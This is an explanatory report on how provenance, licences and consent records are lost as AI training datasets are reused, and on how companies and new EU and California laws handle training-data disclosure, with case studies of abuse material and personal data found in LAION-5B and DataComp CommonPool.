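Each group in this illustration keeps most of the records it receives, but most of the original records are gone by the end. The calculation assumes that each step loses records independently and that nobody recovers any. In practice, a group that deletes the column of web addresses loses all of them at once. If nobody asked for consent, there are no consent records for later groups to preserve.

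Reuse on this scale is normal for language models. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular datasets for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained language model to follow instructions or solve problems. AI agents read each dataset's description, papers, code pages and blog posts to find the earlier datasets it drew on, then did the same for those. The researchers ended up with 430 datasets and 971 links between them. The average depth was 2.92 for mathematics datasets and 1.05 for general-purpose ones, so a chain of four steps is long but plausible.

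The links that Li and colleagues describe as largely undocumented might be more accurately called scattered, since the agents found them by reading documentation. Any link that nobody wrote down is missing from the count. Even scattered records can mislead a model builder. The dataset Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Caco-1.3M's creators never added the test themselves, but the questions came in with earlier datasets. A model trained on those questions could score well on Omni-Math by remembering the answers.

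### What the documentation of 114 voice datasets covers

In *TEDI* (Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators), researchers at Sony AI compared documentation across collection methods for 114 datasets that contain human voices, including speech recordings and videos. They found 77 by searching a website that links papers to datasets and keeping those with more than ten citations. The others came from related papers and the researchers' knowledge of the field, so the sample favours well-known datasets.

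There are 143 indicators, each phrased as a question about the documentation, such as whether it mentions that data subjects gave consent. A "yes" means only that the information is there. The researchers also sorted the datasets by seven collection methods:

| Method | How creators get the data | Share of main data sources |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped | Copy large amounts from the internet automatically | 30% |
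| Derived | Take it from an existing collection | 25% |
| Direct collection | Record people whose identity they know | 23% |
| Crowdsourced | Gather it from volunteers or paid workers, who are usually anonymous to them | 11% |
| Sampled | Select items that are easy to get or suit a purpose | 8% |
| Proprietary | Use data they own or believe they lawfully hold | 7% |
| Synthetic | Generate it artificially | 2% |

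The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some datasets combine methods. Derived data makes up an even larger share (52%) of the datasets' secondary material, such as speech extracted from video.

Collection method varies with dataset size. Creators collected most datasets of up to 10 hours directly, often in a laboratory. They used a wide variety of methods for datasets between 10 and 1,000 hours, and relied mostly on scraping for larger ones.

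Documentation for the vast majority of datasets covered usefulness, for example by reporting how well models performed a task. Most datasets, except proprietary ones, also had some documentation of provenance. Ownership and licensing were the only ethical matters covered for more than half of the datasets, and mentioning a licence was enough to count. Documentation for scraped and derived datasets mostly left out privacy and consent. Creators who collected data directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to cover ethical matters, and just over half of the crowdsourced datasets had some information on pay.

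The researchers deliberately scored generously. They grouped the indicators into categories and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if it satisfied any one indicator. The consent category has nine indicators, including whether people agreed, whether their agreement was voluntary and informed, whether they could withdraw during or after collection, and whether the creators removed people who had not consented. A dataset documented with one sentence saying that speakers could stop a recording session would get the same "yes" for consent as a dataset with a full consent form and a withdrawal procedure.

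Most scraped and derived datasets failed a very easy test, which strengthens the finding on consent. The finding on provenance is weaker because its indicators cover the dataset's purpose, authors and sponsors as well as the origin of the data. A paper could earn credit for naming the dataset's authors without documenting where the recordings came from.

The comparison also can't show that scraping causes documentation to leave out consent, because teams that record people in a laboratory may be more careful in general or may answer to an ethics board. But there is a simple mechanism behind the pattern. Recording an actor requires speaking to her and usually involves a signed form, while running a crawler involves neither and leaves the researcher with no record of consent to copy into the datasheet.

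### How licences go missing or change

Licences are the easiest part of a dataset's history to trace, because most have standard names. If a dataset's licence information is lost when the data is scraped or reused, other information about its sources has probably been lost too.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit by a volunteer group of machine-learning and legal experts, compared the licences that the creators of 1,858 text datasets had originally chosen with the entries on three popular websites. The sites gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to 30% by searching papers and project pages by hand. On Hugging Face, 1,289 entries gave no licence, but the auditors found that the creators of 894 of those datasets had stated their terms elsewhere.

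The audit also found that the licence label was too permissive for 27% of datasets on Hugging Face and 29% on GitHub. These figures count a blank entry as permissive if the creators had restricted commercial use. Without the blanks, the Hugging Face figure falls to 15.5%. People who uploaded datasets had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Sources were harder to recover than licences. Volunteers read about 500 papers to trace the text, and for 7% of the datasets the best available answer was an undisclosed web page.

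Longpre and colleagues extended the work in 2024 to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Specialists traced each one to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code pages, websites and papers. Speech datasets once came mainly from phone calls, audiobooks and recording sessions. By 2024, YouTube supplied 69% of the speech data and 71% of the video data, nearly a million hours of each.

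| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with no licence or statement of intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Datasets whose own licence forbids commercial use | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Data with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Data whose sources are restricted although the dataset's licence is permissive or missing | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The last two rows measure the amount of data, in hours or pieces of text, so a few enormous datasets can dominate them. A dataset also counts as restricted even if only one of its sources is. For text, the restriction is often a clause in an AI company's terms that forbids using its model's output to build a competitor, and whether such a clause binds a third party is an open legal question. The figures therefore show that a developer who reads only the dataset's licence will usually miss a restriction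 that someone tried to impose, not that 99% of video data is illegal to use.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) later automated the search in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, using an AI agent built at LG AI Research. The agent looks up a dataset's licence, finds the datasets, models and websites its creators used, and repeats the search for each of those. Of 2,852 datasets that seemed commercially usable from their own licences, only 605 (21%) still did after the agent traced their dependencies. The agent missed less than 19% of dependencies, while human experts missed more than 35%. Sohn (2025) reports that the agent takes an average of 53 seconds per dataset, compared with more than 2,400 seconds for a human reviewer, and costs $0.29 per dataset.

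The 21% figure depends on a cautious rule that gives each dataset, on each criterion, the worst score of anything in its ancestry, so one doubtful source lowers the result for everything built on it. LG's full framework also has a criterion for whether data subjects consented, but the researchers left it out of the published scoring because they considered it mainly for use within companies. A dataset could therefore be among the 605 even if nobody had checked whether its data subjects consented.

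In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences further, from datasets to models and on to software applications, using records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They found that only 20.7% of non-commercial licences survived the step from dataset to model. For share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to release it on the same terms, the figure was 3.9%. Permissive licences replaced most of those that were lost. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 analysis of 1.86 million models, found that as people adapted one model from another, licences became more permissive or switched to copyleft terms, and the models' description pages became shorter and relied more on templates.

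*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the Queen's studies, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model still had one 88.8% of the time, so a developer looking at the model would see no sign of a problem. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but no type of restrictive licence survived in more than 7%.

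The top tenth of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models linked to it have one. Properly documenting a few popular datasets would therefore fix a large share of these cases.

Permissive licences normally require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked for these documents. Of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Even when a dataset had both documents, only 16 of 58 linked models (27.6%) kept its copyright notice. Applications kept the notices of properly documented models in 5.75% of cases.

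These real survival rates are far below the invented 0.8. Among 27 applications where both the dataset and the model had complete documents, 12 kept both notices, whereas multiplying the rates would suggest that fewer than 2% of applications do. The sample is small, but it suggests that losses aren't independent, probably because developers tend to keep either everything or nothing, depending on how careful they are.

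All three Queen's studies cover just part of the field, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. The studies also compare labels and files, but don't establish what the law requires. Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as a copy or adaptation of its training data, so dropping a dataset's licence from a model isn't always a breach. It still removes information about the terms on which someone released the data.

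### Does scale force the omission?

Creators of very large datasets can reasonably say that they can't contact millions of people for consent, but they can still record their sources. A crawler needs a page's address to copy it. At roughly 100 characters each, the addresses of a million clips would take up about 100 megabytes, less than many single videos. Publishing the list could lead strangers to the people in the clips, which can be a good reason to withhold it, but the creators could still keep and describe it.

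The argument is stronger for consent, but it has exceptions. Common Voice, an ongoing project in which volunteers donate recordings of their speech in many languages, had more than 30,000 hours when Sony's researchers examined it. It was the only crowdsourced dataset of that size in their sample. Golos has 1,240 hours of Russian speech, about 90% of it gathered through a crowdsourcing platform, and FLEURS has 1,400 crowdsourced hours in multiple languages. So a team can collect more than 1,000 hours, the point at which scraping becomes the main method, from people who know they are contributing. Still, Common Voice is only about a thirtieth the size of the YouTube speech that Longpre and colleagues counted.

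*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony AI built FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and areas. Outside companies recruited the participants, who sent in pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The consent forms explain how others will use the images and cover biometric data. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. The team used an image generator to paint over passers-by and others who hadn't agreed to appear, and checked every picture by hand.

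The team collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and kept roughly a third. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project over two to three years.

At $10.75 an image, a million images would cost almost $11 million before fixed costs, which a large company could afford. Hardly anyone could afford a billion images, at almost $11 billion. Consent accounts for only part of the price, because Sony also paid for detailed labels, worldwide recruitment and unusually high wages. GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 images without human subjects, cost $1.08 an image, not counting researchers' time.

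FHIBE is also a test set for finding bias, so it needs fewer pictures than a training set does. Xiang and colleagues say that collecting data this way at training scale needs more research. They also found that FHIBE's pictures were less varied than scraped ones. People were closer to the camera and nearer the centre, which probably made the pictures easier for many models. Scraping the web yields more pictures of people in awkward poses and bad light.

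Scale can't explain why small datasets leave out consent. The university group with 10,000 voice clips had only 162 speakers from public videos, and could have messaged each of them in a day or two. It could have left out anyone who didn't reply, or recorded that it had no answer. A fair test of the scale argument would compare scraped and directly collected datasets of the same size. Sony's audit reports results and dataset sizes by collection method, but not documentation rates for scraped datasets of different sizes.

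### When documentation doesn't mention consent

Documentation can lack a consent statement even when people consented, because nobody may have recorded their agreement. The creators may instead have relied on a law that allows them to use personal data without consent, and each case calls for a different remedy.

If nobody asked the people in a dataset for consent, as with most scraped data, its creators can only contact them now, remove them, or state that they did not ask. A permissive licence on the source doesn't provide that consent. Xiang and colleagues note that many dataset developers wrongly assume that Creative Commons licences, which let people share creative work on set terms, cover privacy. A photographer can grant such a licence without the knowledge of the person in the photograph.

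If people consented but the documentation omits this, the original team may still have the consent forms. Creators of derived datasets are especially likely to leave out consent because they may assume that readers will look up the parent dataset. The original consent may also not cover the new use, as with the volunteers who recorded the audiobooks in LibriSpeech. Their recordings came from LibriVox, which has since supplied three speech datasets of more than 10,000 hours each.

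Xiang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared FHIBE with 27 other image datasets that researchers had used to test for bias. Only four came with a statement that the people in them had consented. The documentation for two of these, Casual Conversations v2 and the Chicago Face Database, didn't explain how they had consented. Dollar Street's creators did, but they hadn't listed AI development as a purpose or shown that people had agreed to the use of their biometric data.

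Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may claim a legitimate interest instead, and a public university may rely on a task in the public interest. An outsider can't assess whether the claim is valid unless the dataset's creators say which one they are making. Fair use, which AI developers often invoke in the United States, is a defence against copyright claims and doesn't address whether a speaker agreed to the use of her voice.

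The university group should therefore also name the legal basis, if any, it relied on for the 162 speakers it never contacted. Anyone who later merges the clips into a larger dataset should copy the consent details for both groups of speakers, or write "unknown" and name the original dataset so readers know whom to ask.

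## Why commercial developers disclose little about training data

Most companies that train commercial models publish neither the data nor a full list of its sources, so outsiders usually have only the company's own statements. The company has reason to keep those short, because a precise list of sources could help a competitor copy the model or help an author sue, while a good benchmark score can help sell it.

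xAI, which develops the Grok models, has made part of this argument in court. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal judge to block a California law on training-data disclosure. It argued that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in technical details about datasets, and pointed out that it already publishes test results. That is an open defence of giving the public model-facing information instead of information about the data. But xAI's lawyers wrote it to win a case, so it is better evidence of what the company wants to keep secret than of what consumers want to know.

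### Reasons companies give and reasons others infer

Trade secrecy is the best-documented reason. xAI told the court that the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them are all trade secrets. For example, it said, many developers who need legal data might use court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, could gain an advantage. xAI argued that if it revealed such details, competitors would immediately go after the sources they were missing. It said its precautions include confidentiality agreements for all employees and limiting access to each dataset to staff who need it.

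Trade secrecy can explain why a company describes its model more fully than its data, but not why it would withhold the data's origins in particular. xAI also wants to keep the size of its dataset secret, and size is relevant to the model rather than to where the data came from.

Fear of copyright claims is probably just as important, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, infer that ongoing lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case in 2025. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that Grok's developers had trained it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Publishing a list of training data makes it much easier for authors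 to start a lawsuit, because they don't have to guess whether their books were used.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, spoke at a California legislative panel against making developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Gray said that AI companies were cooperating more with copyright holders and that lawmakers should focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes. OpenAI's motive may be fear of lawsuits, but that is an inference.

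Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have also cited security as a reason for withholding some of the information the index covers, though this information may not include training data. A similar argument could apply to data, since someone who knew which small websites a company crawls could plant misleading text on them. That risk would be a reason to withhold a list of addresses, but it would hardly justify withholding the months when the data was collected.

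Privacy is the least documented motive. A company might reasonably worry that a detailed description would expose people in the data, as the NIST draft warns. It might also not want to disclose that it trained a model on customers' messages, because customers and regulators would ask what legal basis it had. Both motives are plausible but inferred.

Contracts may also limit what developers disclose. News organisations have widely reported that AI companies license text from publishers and online platforms, and a licence can include a confidentiality clause. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM named its licensed sources.

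Competition is a weak reason for silence about consent, because knowing that a developer never obtained it wouldn't help a rival build a better model. An admission that nobody asked the people in the data could help a claimant, so liability is the likelier explanation, unless the company never had any consent records to publish.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found

The index measures what companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers from Stanford and other universities published editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted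 their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could dispute the results.

Twelve indicators concern data acquisition. To earn all of them, a company must name its five largest sources of each kind of data, such as public datasets, licensed material and customers' usage data. It must also describe how it tells customers that it trains on their data, and how it pays and protects the workers who write or label examples. No indicator covers whether people who appear in scraped data consented. Another five cover data properties, including size and the mix of languages. Four cover capabilities, meaning what the model can do and how well it does on tests.

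| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 75% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 50% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 0% |
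| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 40% |

Twelve of the 13 companies, all except Midjourney, published capability evaluations. That 92% is not directly comparable with the 31% for data acquisition, because it comes from a single indicator and the 31% comes from twelve. Across all four capability indicators the average was only 40%, and four companies scored higher on data acquisition than on capabilities. Companies much less often published what a reader would need to check their evaluation scores. Only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

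The 15% for data properties also complicates the pattern. A model builder would want to know a dataset's size and languages, yet companies disclosed these even less often than how they acquired the data. Companies seem to treat the data as a whole as a commercial secret.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish evaluations because evaluations help to market a model. They also point out that such incentives can't explain the differences between companies. IBM earned all 12 points for data acquisition and OpenAI earned one, though both face the same copyright law. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers may want to know about the data before a purchase. If so, commercial pressure can also encourage disclosure, though the index doesn't test this explanation.

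The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some indicators stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. Companies that submit their own reports tend to score higher, and every company in the 2024 edition had submitted one, but six of the 13 in 2025 had not.

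Some companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, including OpenAI (down 14 points), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). OpenAI and Meta submitted reports both times, so a lack of participation can't explain their lower scores, but stricter indicators might. The researchers did find companies withholding information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The safest conclusion is that disclosure was low in 2025 and that some companies disclosed less than before, though the overall size of the decline is unknown.

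### The European Union's training-content summary

The 2025 scores are for flagship models that the companies and researchers selected as of May that year. Since then, laws in the European Union and California have begun requiring developers to disclose information about training data.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. On 24 July 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees this duty, published a six-page template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and broadly describes the types of training data. In the second, it lists its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets,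 scraped material, user data, synthetic data and other sources. In the third, it explains how it respected limits on copying for data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The summaries' stated purpose is to help people enforce their rights, including copyright and data protection rights, but the Act calls for them to be broad rather than technically detailed. Providers don't have to list individual works. The template has no section on consent or data workers, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend adding the legal basis for using customers' data. A company that trained on the 10,000 voice clips could report both private recordings and scraped videos without mentioning that 162 speakers had never agreed.

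Blankvoort and colleagues looked for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar but differently titled document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 items for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether readers could find and understand it).

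| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Four of the five documents therefore followed the template well, which shows that a provider can complete it. But they came mostly from small organisations that emphasise openness, and the scores don't measure how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI, for example, scored 100% for every data-source section, but it reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little. One evaluator scored each document and a second checked the result. Both worked from the documents themselves, so a clear but false answer could have scored well.

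Phi-4's low score needs a caveat, because Microsoft never labelled the document as its official summary. The document was still uninformative. Its answer to a question about whether public data had gone into the model was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it omitted the part on the sources and uses of customers' data.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI dated *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, just before enforcement could begin. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September and also covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered, though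 the company may simply have needed the year to prepare. Under the Act, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. The only exemptions are for certain security, aviation and defence systems. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation on their own websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets. PPC Land (2026) lists the 12 topics it must cover:

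- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or is in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing
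- the period of collection
- the dates of first use in development
- whether the system uses synthetic data

About half of these items concern where the data came from, so the law isn't weighted towards model use the way many templates are. It also covers the period of collection, which dataset papers often leave out. The list doesn't include consent or the treatment of data workers.

Companies describe their training data in very general terms. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI names publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that OpenAI also dates the start of its collection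 to around 2018, and that xAI's disclosure likewise names only broad groups of sources. On the purpose of its datasets, Inflection AI writes in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that they further a mission to create AI that unites "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", which doesn't explain what any dataset is for.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under California's training data statute as early guideposts and expects many other developers to base their own on them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), both companies kept closely to the statute's "high-level summary" wording and did not give details about particular datasets.

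The law itself sets no penalty. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected California to enforce the law through the state's unfair competition law, and that the state's justice department has requested money to do so. Nobody yet knows how much detail would satisfy a court.

### xAI's legal challenge

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, and the next day published what it called a limited disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. Its case rests on three arguments. It claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset".

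Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land reports that he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. The judge also rejected the vagueness argument for the time being, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

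The speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than political speech. He said that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but that wasn't enough to block the law. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data to compare models, which undercuts xAI's claim that only competitors would benefit.

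xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and companies must comply with the law in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

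Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome of xAI's lawsuit depends largely on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. If they adopt the strictest test and rule for xAI, companies could use the decision to challenge disclosure laws that go beyond training data, including AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Between a full list and a broad summary

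Developers have a stronger case for withholding some details than others. A complete list of sources, with the share of each and the methods for cleaning them, could well save a competitor months of experiments. Popular AI reports that xAI argued in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California responds that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. It is hard to see how a competitor would benefit from learning when a company collected its data, whether it trained on customers' messages or what it paid its annotators.

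Rights holders need more detail than the current summaries provide. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings may find a source and a collection period worth checking, but she can't look up the drawing. Researchers have similar complaints. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief to the Ninth Circuit from AI researchers and two non-profit organisations, who argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. They support the law, but a phrase such as "publicly available data" would hardly give them that information.

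Instead of publishing a full list, developers could answer individual requests. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412*, introduced in February 2025, would have applied this approach to copyright. As introduced, it would have let a copyright owner who didn't receive the required list or notice sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Competitors would learn less from individual answers than from a public list. But the right to ask would belong to copyright owners, and a person who appears in a video often doesn't own it. Answering requests also wouldn't reduce the risk of lawsuits, so companies worried about liability would probably still object.

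A developer can also disclose that it is withholding information. Wan and colleagues generally award a point if the developer explains that a contract prevents disclosure. Readers then at least know that the source exists and why it isn't named.

Confidential inspection would reveal more than any other form of disclosure that doesn't help competitors. Courts already use a version of it. xAI notes that judges have issued protective orders to keep AI training data confidential during lawsuits, including one against OpenAI. xAI cites these orders as proof that the information is valuable, but they also show that outsiders can examine a company's data without making it public. An independent auditor could do the same before any lawsuit, searching for a speaker's recordings or asking to see the consent forms, and then publish only the findings. Few companies allow anything similar. One of the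 index's indicators is whether a third party can access the data directly, and the scores imply that IBM and at most one other company met it.

An auditor would need access to the data itself, because a company's own list may be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta in September 2026, the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer the likelihood it had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

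## What the gap means for safety checks and accountability

Missing sourcing information makes some safety checks impossible and barely affects others. Someone who has the files can find a picture of a passport without knowing where it came from, but can't tell whether the passport's owner agreed to the picture's use. Developers can also run checks on their own data that outsiders can't.

### Finding illegal and private content

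LAION-5B is a table of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained image generators on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset.

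The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so they didn't have to view the pictures. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where possible.

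The Observatory's summary reports hundreds of known images, while SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000. Both figures are minimums because the researchers checked only part of the dataset, and matching fingerprints of known images can't detect new ones.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the detected material. It could correct its own table but not the copies others had downloaded. Fortune (2023) reports that the Observatory called on anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it. The Observatory also wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

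LAION needed to search effectively for this material before releasing the dataset. Better documentation would not have prevented the problem, because LAION had published the web address of every image and the origin of the data was already public. According to a 404 Media report copied in the AI Incident Database, public chat messages show that LAION's leaders knew their program might have collected such material.

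In 2025, Amazon found and removed hundreds of thousands of pieces of suspected abuse material from its data before training, but child safety officials said it gave them no information about the source, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon said the material came from external sources and that it could provide no further details. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. None of the material was AI-generated, although Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that many people had assumed it was.

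In both cases, people found the material by inspecting the data. The Stanford researchers also had a web address for each match, which they could pass on to get the picture removed. Amazon's reports gave NCMEC little to follow up on. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a source record makes a search more useful, because it can lead investigators to the person who posted an image and perhaps to the child in it.

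### What a datasheet warning leaves out

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a similar table of 12.8 billion images and captions. Its curators took the image links from snapshots of the web made between 2014 and 2022. They warned in its datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Their download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

In April 2025, for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries from the dataset, one in every thousand. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal information, then inspected flagged images by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

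They also searched for CVs and job application letters. Of 3,634 images that matched their keywords and were still available, 805 showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a public profile or news story that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title and university. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, this count suggests about 168,000 such documents in the full dataset. Hong and colleagues give a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and treat the lower figure as a minimum because their search missed many CVs.

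To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's tool had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed that 854 showed real people. For the whole dataset, that gives:

> 854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images with unblurred faces

Their range is 100 to 119 million. Many of the missed faces would be hard to recognise because most were small, but some pictures were clear and a few included the person's name.

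The datasheet's warning was therefore accurate, but readers could not tell from it how much sensitive data there was or how often the blurring failed. Test results for the privacy tools would have been more useful. The curators had published accuracy figures for their face detector, which showed that it missed some faces.

Hong and colleagues couldn't establish by inspection whether people had agreed to the use of their documents. They traced one social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different website. The person may have posted the document and later deleted it without knowing about the copy. A web address records where a program found a file, which may not be where the file came from.

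### Overlap between training and test data

Anyone who has both the training data and the test data can compare them directly to find overlap like that between Caco-1.3M and Omni-Math. CommonPool's curators removed images that matched their test sets before releasing the dataset.

An outsider checking whether a model's training data included the test questions needs the names and versions of the training datasets, or at least the date when collection ended. Test questions written and published after that date can't be in the training data, although older material they were based on may be. Dataset papers rarely give collection dates, and the companies in the 2025 transparency index didn't disclose the overlap between their training data and the test questions.

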